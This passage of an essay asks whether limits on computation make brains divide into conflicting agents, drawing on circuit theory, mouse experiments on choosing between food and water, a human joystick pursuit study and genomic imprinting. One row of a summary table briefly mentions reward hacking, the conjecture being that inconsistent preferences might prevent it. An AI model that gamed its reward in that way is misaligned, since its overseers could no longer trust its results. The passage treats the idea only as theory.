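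This describes a conflict in the full sense, since the two preferences rank eating and refusing in opposite orders. It also suggests how a losing preference could keep its influence. But the post assumes that preferences compete for influence and contains no formal model, so it doesn't show that a resource limit would make the competition worthwhile. Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment, is that competition might eliminate some preferences. Suppressing the wish to get drunk tonight helps satisfy the wish to be productive tomorrow, but resisting a promise about next week does nothing for a wish that concerns only tonight. The commenter notes, however, that plenty of people go on drinking.

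### From specialists to opposed goals

The limits can be compared by what they produce and how well the evidence supports it.

| Limit | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | A divided design can tie with the best unified one but can't beat it | Proof, if the payoff depends only on behaviour |
| Circuit size | Most functions are out of reach, and in some tasks the best circuit can be read as a set of conflicting agents | Counting proof for the first part, and Livnat and Pippenger's theorem about a restricted kind of circuit for the second |
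| Cost of wiring | Modules without opposed objectives | Simulations of small networks |
| Memory | Bias, and disagreement between individuals | Wilson's mathematical result for a single decision about one unchanging fact |
| Cost of reading evidence | Later evidence is ignored | Simple proof |
| Cost of choosing a method | A small number of systems, often one fast and one slow | Models of two kinds of decision |
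| Cost of thinking | Switches between habit and control under one objective | Several models and some experiments, with the two controllers assumed |
| Length of description | A simple process beside a complex one | One model that fits findings from several fields |
| Time, or total complexity | Possibly separate planning agents | Conjecture |
| No direct access to the outside world | Possibly inconsistent preferences that prevent reward hacking | Conjecture |

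The better-supported results mostly describe what a finished circuit, network or automaton does when it makes the best use of a scarce resource. The outcome is usually specialisation or a predictable error. The design is good because of what its parts do, whether or not they also have goals.

A goal makes a difference when a part has to find its own behaviour by planning or learning, as the simulated bird did. But a resource limit favours real conflict only if it makes private goals useful to at least two parts and the animal meets situations where those goals conflict. A shortage of gates, memory or wiring doesn't guarantee either condition.

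## Do animal brains behave as these models suggest?

Livnat and Pippenger's result shows that inner conflict can be compatible with natural selection, so a biologist who observes it need not treat it as a flaw. Like their conclusion about groups, the result shows only what is possible, not that any particular brain is divided because of limits on computation.

Their use of "conflict" differs from that of some biologists who study social groups, who sometimes reserve the word for parties whose genes would do best under different outcomes. An animal's body cells and the cells that become its eggs or sperm don't conflict in this sense. Resources that go to one kind of cell can't go to the other, but both kinds carry the same genes, so the same division suits both. Neurons in one brain also share the same genes, so evidence of conflict between them has to come from what the parts of the brain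 do.

### What would count as evidence

To show that an animal brain fits these models, a biologist would first need to find two separable parts, meaning that a change in one leaves the other working as before. Each part would have to follow its own objective, which is hard to establish from behaviour, and the two objectives would have to conflict. The biologist would also need to show that the conflict persists because every brain built from the same resources without it performs worse.

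A drop in performance when one part is switched off doesn't establish the last point, because switching off a part removes its useful work along with its opposition to other parts. The animal with the three-element circuit does worse if either comparator stops vetoing approaches, but a car also does worse without its brakes, and we wouldn't say that its brakes and engine have different goals.

To test whether internal conflict helps a brain, the right comparison is with a brain that has the same resources but no conflicting agents. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* made roughly that comparison in simulation, but nobody can build a mouse whose brain lacks such conflict. Biologists have to rely on indirect evidence, and the best place to look for it is in an animal with two needs that it can't meet at once.

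### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay put. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, now known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in the same situation.

Richman and colleagues restricted each mouse's food and water, then held its head still in front of two spouts that were equally easy to reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. On about two thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse got whichever one it licked towards first. On the other trials, a different odour signalled no reward. A mouse could make hundreds of choices before it was full.

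Richman and colleagues considered three ways a mouse might choose between two needs. It could satisfy one completely before turning to the other, always serve the greater need and so alternate regularly, or pick at random each time. None of these matched the 22 sessions they recorded from 15 mice. The mice made the same choice many times in a row and then suddenly switched.

The lengths of these runs fitted a process in which each choice depends mainly on the one before. The fitted chance of ending a run was about 6% per choice, so the average run was about 16 choices long. Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one much better than the balance of its needs did. When the two needs were nearly equal, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time.

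In a further experiment, Richman and colleagues used light to activate neurons that normally respond to thirst, for ten seconds at a time, in mice that were hungry but had drunk enough water. Although the stimulation was the same each time, a mouse sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes carried on eating. Mice that switched often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

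### A choice before the choice

Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice, with four probes that passed through regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. They focused on the second before each odour, when the mouse couldn't know the odour's timing or whether it would signal a reward. About 20% of the neurons already carried information about what the mouse would choose, and together the recorded neurons predicted the choice with high accuracy.

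This activity predicted the next choice about as well after an unrewarded trial as after a rewarded one, but less well just before a switch. This suggests that it was not only a trace of the last reward, because such a trace would not fade specifically before a switch. Small movements also predicted the next choice, though less well than the neurons did.

To explain the results, Richman and colleagues borrowed an equation that physicists use for a particle jostled by water molecules. The brain's current goal is a point *x* that moves over a landscape with one hollow for food, one for water and a region for other needs. The equation has the form

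$$dx = -a\,\nabla U(x,t)\,dt + b\,dW.$$

*U* is the height of the landscape and ∇*U* is its slope, so the first term moves the point downhill. The second term adds random noise, *dW*, and *a* and *b* set the strengths of the two terms. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst deepens the water hollow. Each hollow becomes shallower as the mouse eats or drinks. When the odour arrives, the mouse chooses according to where the point is.

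The point usually stays in one hollow, so the mouse repeats the same choice until several random pushes together carry the point over the ridge. The point would remain in one hollow if there were too little noise, and the mouse would keep switching choices if there were too much. Richman and colleagues fitted only three constants to the mice's choices: *a*, *b* and the weight of hunger and thirst relative to other needs.

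The fitted model also reproduced results from outside the ordinary sessions. In the model, artificial thirst changed only some choices, as it had in the light experiment. A simulated mouse was also more likely to switch the longer it waited between choices, because the point had more time to wander. Real mice did the same, although the match was only moderate. In a final test on two mice, with no spouts or odours present, activating the thirst neurons moved brain activity towards the pattern that preceded water choices, but again only sometimes.

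### One goal or two rivals?

Richman and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for a single goal state spread across the brain. In Stanford University's *Survival drives*, Richman said that thirst and hunger "don't act as direct forces on behavior" but influence the mouse's current goal. In the same article, Luo, one of the senior researchers, pointed out that random switching lets the mice meet both needs in the long run.

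The model fits this interpretation, since it has a single moving point and no competing components. But if the landscape is made by adding a hollow for food to a hollow for water, its slope is the sum of two pulls, so the same equation could describe two agents pulling the point in different directions. The model's success is good evidence that the mouse has one goal at a time, but it tells us little about whether agents compete to set that goal.

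The light experiment also doesn't settle whether the thirst component is selfish. The mouse drank when it needed no water because the light forced its thirst neurons to fire. Forcing them to fire would cause the same mistake even if they normally signaled the need for water accurately.

A stronger test would change one need and measure the neurons that track the other. Researchers could make a mouse hungrier while keeping its need for water constant. If its thirst neurons then fired more, and the mouse drank more than was good for it, their signal would seem to exaggerate the need for water, as the selfish systems in Alonso and colleagues' model have an incentive to do. If the neurons' firing still matched the need for water, there would be less reason to call them selfish.

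Neuroscience News' *Hunger May Be More Motivating Than Thirst, Anxiety or Fear* describes experiments on hunger neurons in mice. Hunger suppressed thirst, anxious behaviour, inborn fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the mouse could get at food. A component that pursued food regardless of the animal's other needs might suppress its rivals all the time. A cooperative component would hold back when there was no food to gain, but so would a selfish one that had to use energy each time it suppressed its rivals.

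A single objective, with no internal conflict, can also explain the long runs. In the wild, food and water are rarely side by side. Suppose a mouthful of either takes 5 seconds and the walk between them takes 60. A mouse that switched after every mouthful would average 65 seconds per mouthful, while one that switched after every 16 would average less than 9. The mice in the experiment didn't have to walk between spouts, but they may have kept a habit that saves time in the wild. The experiment also didn't measure whether another pattern of choices would have served the mice better, so it doesn't directly test bounded optimality.

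### People who chase two targets at once

A mouse at the spouts has to lick one or the other, but a person with a joystick can steer between two targets, so a joystick game can show whether two goals influence a movement at the same time. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues used such a game in *Neural basis of compositional control* (*Nature*, August 2026).

Players moved a circle around a screen to catch fleeing squares. Each square's colour showed its speed and point value, and the more valuable squares were faster. A round ended when the player caught a square or after 20 seconds. Fifty healthy people played the game, along with 19 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

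Chericoni and colleagues described each player as having one controller per target. A controller is a rule that turns the gap between the player and a target, in position and speed, into a push on the joystick. If *u*₁ is the push that would best pursue the more valuable target and *u*₂ the push for the other, the actual push is

$$u = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2.$$

The weight *w* can change from moment to moment. At *w* = 1 the player pursues only the more valuable target, and at *w* = 0 only the other. If one target is to the right and the other straight ahead, *w* = 0.5 sends the player diagonally between them, which keeps both within reach. If the targets are on opposite sides, the two pushes cancel at *w* = 0.5 and the player dithers.

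Players spent 36% to 43% of their time with *w* between 0.15 and 0.85, which Chericoni and colleagues counted as a blend of the two pursuits. No one can observe *w* directly, so these percentages depend on estimates. When Chericoni and colleagues simulated players with known weights, the correlation between estimated and true weights averaged 0.57, so the estimate for any single moment is uncertain. A blend of controllers also explained the movements better than a model in which the player always pursued one target at a time, and better than one in which the player combined the information about both targets before reacting to it. They caution that this comparison shows only which model does best relative to the others.

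The players both blended competing goals and switched between them. Chericoni and colleagues identified 6,366 complete switches from one target to the other, although Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond yes or no* presents the main finding as evidence that the brain blends goals and does not simply switch between them. Players were also less likely to switch the longer they had been pursuing a target, so they had some of the mice's persistence. The tasks may explain most of why people blended goals while mice switched, because the joystick let players compromise, while the mice had to choose between two spouts.

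### Who sets the weights?

The patients' electrodes recorded 903 neurons in three regions. In each region, the firing of some neurons varied with *w*, but the timing differed.

| Region | Neurons recorded | Share whose firing varied with *w* | Could activity reveal the direction of a switch? | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 254 | 16.9% | Yes, before and after it | Adjusts the weights |
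| Hippocampus | 546 | 17.2% | Only after it | Tracks the current state and helps to plan |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 103 | 39.8% | No | Tracks what the options are worth |

In the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the activity of one group of neurons rose before a switch and peaked around the time it happened. Part of this rise remained after Chericoni and colleagues accounted for distances, speeds and other features of the chase. From activity in this region, they could predict the direction of a coming switch 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They suggest that the region acts as a "meta-controller", which adjusts how much each controller contributes. However, they recorded the neurons without altering them, so the results don't show whether this activity causes the switches.

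The game is the closer of the two experiments to Livnat and Pippenger's idea, because its case for separate controllers starts from a limit on computation. Chericoni and colleagues argue that finding the best controller for every new set of goals is generally intractable, and that mixing simple controllers is a workable approximation. Ten possible goals form 1,023 combinations of one or more, but a brain that mixes controllers needs only ten of them and a way to set their weights.

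The two controllers also have opposed objectives. Each reduces the distance to its own target, and catching one target ends the round, so they rank the two captures in opposite orders. But Chericoni and colleagues assigned those objectives when they gave each target a controller. They inferred the weights and the strength of each controller's reactions from the players' movements. A controller in the model can't resist a drop in its weight, which makes the arrangement much like GateMod's mixture of skills under a single objective.

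Testing people after long practice might show whether they mix controllers because they can't learn a new one for every combination of goals. If so, someone who played thousands of rounds with the same pair of targets should gradually learn a single controller for that pair and score higher. If they still mixed controllers after that much practice, and still scored lower because of it, another explanation would be more likely.

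### Old designs that selection cannot replace

One such explanation is that the brain is divided because of its history. Natural selection modifies existing animals rather than starting again from scratch. *In the Light of Evolution* (2007) describes organisms as a mix of historical constraint and adaptation. In the lecture *Brain Evolution and Human Cognition: The Accidental Mind*, Linden (2008) argued that we can understand today's human brain only through an evolutionary story.

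In engineering, a kludge is a clumsy fix that leaves the underlying problem in place. The food-and-danger example shows how selection can produce one. Suppose an animal has the three-element circuit that approaches if *f* ≥ 2 and *d* ≤ 2, for a total of 9. A single element that compared food with danger directly would earn 10. Suppose, though, that this element takes two mutations to build, and that after the first it always outputs "yes". If the half-built element replaces the food comparator, the animal approaches whenever *d* ≤ 2, and its total falls to 6. Selection therefore removes the first mutation before the second can occur.

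Now suppose one mutation can add both a comparator and the gate that connects it. A comparator for *d* = 0, joined to the old circuit by an OR gate, raises the total from 9 to 10 at once, so selection favours it, and the animal ends up with five elements that do the work of one.

| Circuit | Elements | Total | Total if a half-built element replaces the food comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 9 | 6 |
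| Patched | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The patch also makes the old design harder to replace. Before the patch, switching to the better element meant losing 3 and then gaining 4. Now it means losing 4 and then gaining 4, so the animal would end up no better off unless it could save something by dropping the spare elements. The separate assessments of food and danger, and the opposition between them, can then last indefinitely. A better design needs fewer elements, so no limit on computation has made this one the best.

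This explanation doesn't depend on the popular story of a rational human brain built on top of an emotional "lizard brain". A kludge requires only that the steps towards a better design make things worse at first. Georgia Tech's *The Myth of the ‘Lizard Brain’* reports research that rejects the 1950s idea that brains evolved in layers, and explains instead how brains evolved by the way they allocate limited space. That account is closer in spirit to bounded optimality, though it concerns the layout of brains and not conflict within them.

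A biologist could test whether the opposition in an animal's circuit reflects evolutionary history or bounded optimality by looking for a better design. If engineers could build a circuit that did the same job better and without the opposition, using the same kinds of element and no more of them, the animal's circuit would not be optimal within its limit. Failure to find one would be weaker evidence, because there are too many possible circuits to check unless the circuits are very small.

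Comparing species could also help show whether a division is optimal or a relic. Octopuses and mammals evolved large brains separately. If a resource limit makes a certain division optimal, both groups should tend to have it where they face similar tasks and limits. If the division is a relic, it should follow ancestry, so close relatives would share it even when their tasks differ, and distant lineages would have different relics. This test would be less clear if the limits were also inherited, since relatives may share a division because they have the same kinds of neuron and wiring.

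### Genes with different interests

Another explanation drops the assumption that the brain has a single purpose. The genes an animal inherits from its mother can benefit from different behaviour than the genes it inherits from its father. The biologist David Haig developed the idea that this conflict might appear within the mind, and *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (Spurrett, 2016) examines it in detail.

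Haig's example is Bob, who has a half-sister, Maddy, on his mother's side. Suppose Bob can give Maddy a benefit *B* at a cost *C* to himself. A gene that Bob got from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy too, so it gains on average if *B*/2 is greater than *C*. A gene from his father has no such chance and only loses. A gene that could not "know" where it came from would have a one in four chance of being in Maddy, and would gain if *B*/4 were greater than *C*. With a cost of 1, the average effects are:

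| Benefit to Maddy | Gene from Bob's mother | Gene from Bob's father | Gene of unknown origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 5 | +1.5 | −1 | +0.25 |

The two sets of genes in the last two rows have opposed interests in the strict biological sense, and we don't have to infer those interests from behaviour.

Opposed interests matter only if they can affect what genes do, and genomic imprinting makes this possible for some genes. Chemical marks set in the egg or sperm change how active a gene is in the offspring, depending on which parent the gene came from. The marks are reset when the offspring makes its own eggs or sperm. Most estimates put the number of imprinted genes in humans between 100 and 1,000, and much of their activity is in the brain.

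Experiments on mouse embryos show that maternal and paternal genes can have opposite effects on body and brain size. Researchers mixed ordinary embryonic cells with cells whose genetic material came only from females or only from males. Extra maternal material led to smaller bodies and larger brains, and extra paternal material led to larger bodies and smaller brains. The maternal cells contributed heavily to the cortex but little to the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and thirst. The paternal cells were relatively common in the hypothalamus but not in the cortex.

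The effect on body size fits the theory well. A fetus that takes more from its mother leaves less for her later offspring, who may have a different father, so paternal genes favour a larger fetus than maternal genes do. Spurrett considers the effects on the brain harder to interpret, because doing so requires a theory of how each parent's genes benefit from more of a particular tissue.

The step from genes to minds is the weakest part of the argument. The biologist Robert Trivers wrote that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Spurrett thinks it unlikely that imprinting produces such selves, and rejects the claim that conflict between genes predicts inconsistent behaviour. Genes can conflict without producing inconsistency. For example, if paternal genes raise the level of a growth hormone and maternal genes lower it, the fetus ends up at some size in between rather than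 alternately growing and shrinking. Spurrett does find it plausible that genes could exploit an existing division of labour in the brain, so that a system that handles one kind of task becomes a proxy for one parent's genes.

If genetic conflict were the cause, inner conflict should be strongest in decisions that help or harm relatives on only one side of the family. It should be weaker in species whose parents mate only with each other, because siblings are then equally related through both parents. It should also change when researchers alter imprinted genes. Bounded optimality predicts none of these patterns. It implies that a hard decision could cause inner conflict even in an animal with no living relatives, and that changing the task's difficulty or the resources for solving it would affect the conflict more than changing family ties.

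Genetic conflict is an unlikely explanation for the behavior of the adult mice at the two spouts. Their food and water came from the apparatus, not from a mother, and a mouse's choice between them didn't deprive its siblings.
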